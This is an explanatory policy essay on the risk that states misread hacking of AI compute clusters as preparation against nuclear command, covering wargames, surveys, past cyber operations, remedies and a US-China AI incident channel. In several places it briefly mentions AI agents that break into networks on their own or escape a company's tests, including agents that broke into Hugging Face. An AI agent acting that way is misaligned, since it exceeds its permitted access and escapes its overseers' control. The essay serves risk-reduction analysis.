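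Fear led some teams to make dangerous choices in the game. Some that had both an exploit and a vulnerability said they had to assume Other State had compromised their command system, so they would attack Other State's system first to gain time. Other teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to automate a launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system alone. Under such orders, a commander who mistook an equipment fault like the one in Wyoming for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

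The game tested the last steps between an intrusion and a nuclear risk. An intelligence report told players that Other State could attack their command system, so they did not have to work out the purpose of an ambiguous intrusion. They started with the belief that a government would reach only after misreading one. That makes their restraint more reassuring, since even teams that accepted the worst interpretation rarely wanted to use nuclear weapons.

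But 23 teams are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If governments in the position of the vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons one time in a hundred, which would be far too high a risk in real life, all 23 teams would still hold back about 79 percent of the time. Even if the true rate were one in ten, there would be a 9 percent chance of seeing no nuclear attacks.

The teams also made only one move in each scenario and faced no live opponent. A team that went on alert never saw Other State do the same, so the game could not show whether two cautious governments would frighten each other. Schneider and colleagues made the two countries equally strong, whereas China and Russia might face an opponent they already suspect of wanting to disarm them.

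### What surveys of the public found

A government that caught hackers in an AI cluster might face public pressure to retaliate. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider measured support for retaliation, including air strikes, after an attack on an American power plant. Schneider (2018) had described the design, which used nine versions of the attack. Each version was a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack that caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

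The effects were the same for each type of attack, so the researchers could separate the reaction to hacking from the reaction to the damage. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The reason is unclear, since other research has found that cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

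Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that cyberattacks that killed Americans greatly increased support for air strikes. People were also more willing to retaliate when the two main parties agreed on who was responsible. A 2022 study discussed in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* found that support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with the severity of the attack, and that it mattered less whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the armed forces. If officials thought the same way, evidence of serious damage to a cluster would alarm them more than the fact that it had military customers.

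A government accused of breaking into a cluster would probably deny it. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are more likely to bring retaliation, but that the retaliation is milder. A denial might therefore make a response to a breach more likely but a nuclear response less likely.

These survey results are useful for estimating public pressure, but they are weak evidence of whether a defender would misread an intrusion. Respondents read about attacks that had already happened, with known effects. A defender who finds a quiet intruder has to guess at the damage, and may imagine something much worse than a power cut. Respondents also read less carefully than wargame players. When Schneider and colleagues tested comprehension of the scenario, 73 percent of survey respondents answered correctly, compared with 97.5 percent of players in the online version of the wargame.

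The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an earlier project that used both crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited through an online work site. About 52 percent of the respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred to escalate with offensive action. In the games, players acting as China's leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how China's actual leaders would respond.

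### Records of past cyber operations

Records of past operations should show whether states often answer hacking with force. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined data on cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute. They found few aggressive attacks meant to have a decisive effect, and no sign that one attack tended to lead to another. They also found that attacks did not deter further attacks.

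By 2019 many researchers held a similar view. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reported on two studies that found it extremely rare for states to escalate a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one. Marks also quoted Schneider as saying that cyberattacks were not unusually escalatory and might be the opposite. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond to a crisis without military force.

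That June, for example, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian systems. Iran did not respond to the cyberattacks with force, and the crisis eased for a time.

Healey and Jervis (2020) think that such findings depend on the period they come from. In times of relative peace, they argue, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders nonlethal options. But conditions between states can change quickly, and in an acute crisis the same operations may increase the pressure. They call this reversal "escalation inversion". For example, a government might welcome a secret, deniable way to respond to an insult in calm times, but fear the same secrecy when it expects an invasion.

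Hacking has drawn an immediate physical response at least once. In May 2019, after stopping a Hamas cyberattack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed the hackers. The two sides were exchanging rockets and air strikes at the time, so the bombing supports Healey and Jervis's point that the surrounding conflict matters. It is poor evidence of how nuclear-armed rivals would respond, because Hamas could not threaten Israel with comparable retaliation.

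The agreement among these studies is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the research teams overlap. Jensen and Valeriano produced several of the studies, and Schneider worked on both the nuclear wargames and the survey of attacks on power plants. The studies did use different methods, which helps. The Cato data also end in 2016, before AI models could break into networks by themselves and before American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon's preparations.

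### Secrecy, peacetime and the missing leaders

On balance, the evidence points to a restrained response. Officials who found hackers in military or nuclear-agency networks disconnected software and called in investigators. Even after the United States concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing attacks, it responded by publishing warnings and removing the hackers from networks, and it is not known to have changed its nuclear alert level.

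Secrecy makes this record less reassuring. Governments rarely announce changes in nuclear alert levels, and an official who had briefly feared a disabling strike would have little reason to admit it. In 1983, during NATO's Able Archer exercise, Soviet forces in Eastern Europe put nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. A detailed American review of the episode stayed secret until 2015. If something similar had happened after a cyber intrusion in 2020, the public might not learn of it for decades.

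There are also very few relevant cases. If every breach like those at Cloud One and the NNSA had a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear alert, three such breaches would still cause no alert about half the time. Larger datasets include hundreds of operations, but most had targets unrelated to nuclear forces.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from peacetime. The missile outage and the breaches at Cloud One and the NNSA happened when the United States was not close to war with another nuclear power. In the 1998 crisis, American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of hacking them, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The main evidence about a severe nuclear crisis comes from wargames, and the players knew that nobody would die.

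Few if any players in the nuclear wargames came from China or Russia, where fear of being disarmed is strongest. About 71 percent were American, and the organizers' list of other nationalities includes neither Chinese nor Russians. Some players came from India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and a history of crises. But most came from countries whose leaders do not worry that a stronger rival could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike, so these players may have found restraint easier than a Chinese or Russian leader would.

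None of these experiments asked players to interpret an intrusion into an AI cluster. A new game could give every team the same incomplete evidence of a break-in at a cluster with military customers, and tell a randomly chosen half that war seemed close. If those teams suspected preparation against nuclear command much more often than the others, that would support the idea that a crisis makes the misreading more likely. Recruiting retired Chinese and Russian officers would be harder than designing the game, but their answers would be more informative than those of another few hundred Americans.

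## Ways to make a misreading less likely

A good remedy has to work in a crisis as well as in peacetime, but it doesn't have to work perfectly. Halving the chance of any one step between an intrusion and a nuclear response halves the chance of the whole sequence, as long as the other steps remain equally likely.

### Keeping nuclear work off shared platforms

A government can keep its nuclear functions off any platform shared with AI developers. Officials who heard of an intruder in a commercial cluster would then have much less reason to connect the intrusion with nuclear forces. In the earlier worked example, a defender in a crisis first put the probability of nuclear preparation at 20 percent, then raised it to 45 percent after investigators found that the intruder controlled the control plane. If separation cut the starting probability to 2 percent, and theft remained three times as likely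 as sabotage, the same finding would raise it only to about 6 percent.

Separating the AI compute used for nuclear command from other AI compute would make a misreading less likely only if the separation covered the control plane, the login system and the administrators' accounts as well as the machines. The models would still come from a commercial developer, so staff would have to test each one before installing it, but current tests can't reliably detect a change hidden in the weights.

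The United States or China could move its nuclear work off shared computing platforms without anyone else's agreement. It would have to pay for computers that often sat idle, and its nuclear staff would usually have older AI models than their colleagues. Nuclear functions probably need only a small share of military computing, so separating them would cost much less than separating all military work. But ordinary networks also feed information to nuclear commanders, and each one left on a shared platform would weaken the claim that the platform has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

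Separation also makes deliberate attacks easier to plan. An enemy preparing a disabling strike would know exactly what it could achieve by shutting down a cluster that served only nuclear forces. For this reason, Schneider expects deliberate nuclear use to be most likely where a separate network has a few large hubs. The government could reduce this risk by spreading the work over many small sites, but that would cost more.

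Officials would also react more strongly to an intruder in the separate network, since a thief after commercial secrets would have no reason to be there. Separation still seems worthwhile for reducing the risk that espionage is misread, because thieves will probably break into commercial clusters far more often than anyone breaks into a well-guarded nuclear network. A government that mainly feared a deliberate attack might decide differently.

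To limit the harm from spying, Acton also suggests that armed forces consider no longer tracking their own mobile nuclear weapons after dispersing them. American missile submarines already work this way, since only the crew knows where a submarine on patrol is. A spy can't steal a location that nobody has recorded, so leaders who found a spy would have less reason to fear that a strike would follow. But commanders would find it harder to coordinate and protect the weapons. A less drastic option would be to keep such locations out of any model or database on a shared platform.

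### Reviewing risky intrusions in advance

The state that does the hacking can reduce the risk by deciding against an alarming intrusion or choosing a less alarming method. Every route to escalation that Acton describes begins with a cyber operation that a state chose to carry out, except a false alarm when no intrusion has occurred.

Acton wants people outside the operating agency to help assess the risk. The officers who plan an operation are not usually trained to judge how foreign leaders would react if they discovered it, so analysts who study those leaders should take part. The planners can also see the intelligence they expect to gain more easily than a small chance of a nuclear crisis. In the United States, Senate-confirmed civilians should generally make the final decision, but the president should decide on any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces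 or command systems. Planners would have to offer at least two options, including one that left those systems alone.

A plan to steal a model from a commercial company could easily escape this kind of review because nobody would think of it as a nuclear matter. Acton accepts that deciding which operations need extra scrutiny would be difficult. An agency could review any intrusion into an AI cluster with military customers and any attempt to take over a cluster's control plane. Its hackers may learn who uses a cluster only after they get inside, so the agency could also require them to stop and seek approval again if they find a military customer.

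The reviewers might then require a less alarming method of theft. In the worked example, suppose the thief used a researcher's account and investigators established that the thief had no access to the control plane. The estimated probability, during a crisis, that the intrusion was preparation against nuclear command systems would fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent, instead of rising to 45 percent. Reviewers could also forbid software that copies itself or deletes data, and postpone new intrusions until any military crisis had ended.

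Reviews would take time and mean losing some intelligence, and more people would learn about secret operations. A rule that sent hundreds of cases to the White House would probably produce hasty approvals. It would also take back some of the freedom that President Trump gave commanders in 2018.

A rival can't see this restraint, so it won't reassure a defender who finds an intruder. But a government can adopt it without trusting anyone. Reviews wouldn't prevent intrusions by criminals or by AI agents that escape from a company's tests, since no agency would have proposed them.

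### Helping AI companies say what an intruder reached

Good records would help officials judge whether an intrusion had any military connection and what the intruder wanted. In the worked example, evidence that the intruder had copied the model weights lowered the estimated probability of nuclear preparation in a crisis from 45 to 12.5 percent. A company can provide such evidence sooner if it has prepared to search its records.

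The most important preparation is to keep logs where an intruder who has taken over the control plane can't edit them. A company can send copies to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion. It can also record how much data leaves each storage system, and keep a digital fingerprint of every model it sends to a military customer. If the military's copy still matches, nobody has changed it since the company took the fingerprint. The check takes little time, though it wouldn't detect tampering during training.

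Companies also need to know whom to call. Pentagon contracts have long given suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting sensitive defense information, and required them to preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. In a crisis, leaders might have to decide how to respond before the 72-hour deadline. A company with military customers could agree with the government on a contact in advance, get security clearances for some of its investigators, and practice sending a first report within a few hours. That first report should separate what investigators have ruled out from what they haven't yet checked.

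The company may not know which of its customers' work matters to nuclear forces, and the government may not want to tell it. So the government should keep its own secret register of what each cluster does for the armed forces. An official could then compare the company's report with the register and find out within minutes whether the intruder had reached anything important. The register would cost little and would not depend on a foreign government believing it. But it would be a very attractive target for spies and would need frequent updates as contracts changed.

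Another drawback of faster reporting is that it gives officials more intrusions to misread. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach to itself, so officials could not misread it, but they would have to interpret many more intrusions if companies had to report every one. Compulsory reporting would therefore do more good if the reports included evidence as well as the news that a foreign state had broken in.

### A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command

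Two or more states could promise not to conduct any cyber operations, including espionage, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. If they kept the promise, there would be fewer intrusions to misread.

Nobody could verify such a pledge the way inspectors verify a limit on missiles, because a government can't prove that it has no hackers in a rival's network. Acton thinks fear of being caught could still enforce it, since each state would be searching its own networks and could respond in kind to an intrusion. But responding in kind would mean breaking into the other side's nuclear networks, perhaps during a crisis, and could punish the wrong state. Economic sanctions would be a safer penalty.

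The states would also have to decide which systems the pledge covered. If it covered only networks used solely for nuclear command, it would leave out many early-warning and communications systems that also serve conventional forces. If it covered everything that supports nuclear command, each side could claim protection for much of its military, and perhaps for a commercial cloud. An enemy could use a precise list to choose targets, but without one, hackers might break the pledge by mistake.

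As a smaller near-term step, Acton suggests that governments assure each other that only a head of state or government may approve an operation against nuclear systems, including shared ones. This might reduce reckless intrusions. But a victim that believed the assurance would assume that a rival's leader had personally approved any intrusion it found, which would make the misreading worse if the malware had spread by accident.

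### What happened after the 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The United States and China have agreed to limit hacking before. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions over Chinese hacking, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies' competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

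Acton concludes that China largely stopped hacking for commercial gain, although it did not comply perfectly. He cites a 2018 assessment by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which found that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before the agreement. Other evidence makes it less clear how much of the decline the agreement caused, or how long its effect lasted. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also cited American pressure and a reorganization of the Chinese military as factors. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, then a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

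The deal seems to have helped for a few years, while China wanted good relations and feared sanctions. A nuclear pledge would give both sides a stronger reason to comply, as Acton argues, because a violation could contribute to a nuclear war. But outsiders would find it harder to check compliance, because governments rarely disclose intrusions into their nuclear networks. Under the earlier deal, private security companies could see break-ins at other private companies and publish what they found.

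The agreement also gives AI developers little protection. According to the 2018 assessment, most of the remaining Chinese activity was against "cleared defense contractors or IT and communications firms". An AI company with Pentagon contracts fits both descriptions. The 2015 promise bars Chinese hackers from stealing its model for a Chinese company, but arguably not from stealing it for the Chinese armed forces.

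### Whether anyone would believe that a cluster was off limits

States could also agree to leave AI clusters alone. Defenders would have good reason to doubt such a promise, because an unreleased model is worth billions of dollars and a rival could secretly steal one. A government that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also find the promise hard to make, because it would give up the ability to sabotage a rival's project.

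A government could publish a list of clusters that have no nuclear role. Foreign hackers would then know which clusters they could enter with less risk of causing alarm. Defenders who found an intrusion in a listed cluster would have less reason to suspect an interest in nuclear weapons, because they would know the hackers had the list.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. They have done so through several crises, so rivals can sustain such a practice. But each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. A nuclear plant is also much easier to identify than the work inside a data center, where a cluster could take on a military task overnight without any change visible to satellites. An adversary would therefore have little reason to rely on a list of data centers during a war.

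The published list would also draw attention to the clusters left off it. If the United States named 45 of its 50 largest clusters, an enemy would study the other five. The United States could hide the important clusters by leaving some harmless ones off too, but an intrusion into one of the harmless ones might then look more alarming than it should. The secret register would give American officials most of the benefit without helping an enemy identify the important clusters.

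### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The agreement that bears most directly on nuclear weapons is still the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, on maintaining human control over their use. It guards against an automated launch after a false alarm, but it does little to prevent the false alarm, because a human officer can also misread an intrusion.

Since then, trade officials have taken over much of the AI dialogue. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the first round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. When the dialogue resumed in September 2026, it was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).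 According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a practical reason for the change is that the trade teams already meet often and have a relatively stable channel. The talks are likely to lean toward subjects such as export controls as a result, according to the same analysis.

Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of the official Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The published wording does not define an incident.

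On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the channel would carry prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's own models. Bessent gave no starting date. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

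After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called the agreement a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It says Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Even Bessent's version would not clearly cover hacking, because at one point he limited it to "major" military operations, and a government might not count a break-in by an AI agent as one.

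The U.S. and Chinese militaries hold separate talks. Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). They also discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

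In September the militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. By mid-November disagreements within the American government were slowing the work, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*, which cited the *South China Morning Post*. An intrusion into an AI cluster with military customers could concern both trade and military officials, and neither government has explained publicly how one group would warn the other.

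### Could the incident channel carry a credible denial?

The channel would be most useful for an accident involving a company's own AI agents. If an American company discovered that its agents had broken into a Chinese cloud provider, Washington could warn Beijing without admitting to espionage, because the break-in would have been accidental. A warning before the Chinese found the agents would be more convincing than an explanation afterward. But the company would have to notice the break-in quickly and tell its government, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

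A denial of state hacking would be much less useful, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. Suppose defenders in a crisis see a 45 percent chance that an intruder is preparing an attack on nuclear systems. If a government preparing such an attack would deny it 95 percent of the time, and every other government would always deny it, a denial should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent.

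A message would be convincing only if the sender gave up something that an attacker would want to keep. For example, the accused government could tell the defenders which accounts and software to remove. If an attacker would do this 5 percent of the time, and a thief or saboteur 30 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to 12 percent. The government would lose its access, so it would probably send such a message only if it seriously feared war. It could do so privately, without formally admitting that the hackers were its own.

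Governments sometimes say more about hacking in private than in public. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had responded to complaints about Volt Typhoon by referring to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as both an indirect admission and a warning, so it was not reassuring.

A channel also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, September 2026) identified mistrust as an obstacle to the new channel too. Regular use in peacetime might help, since staff who had exchanged dozens of accurate warnings about minor incidents would have some basis for judging an unusual one.

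Staffing the channel would cost little, and it could lead to further cooperation. Acton notes that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis was an early step in a long process that eventually let each side inspect the other's nuclear missiles. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could agree there that the channel will cover break-ins at AI clusters as well as accidents with models, and that any warning about a cluster with military customers will also go directly to both defense ministries.
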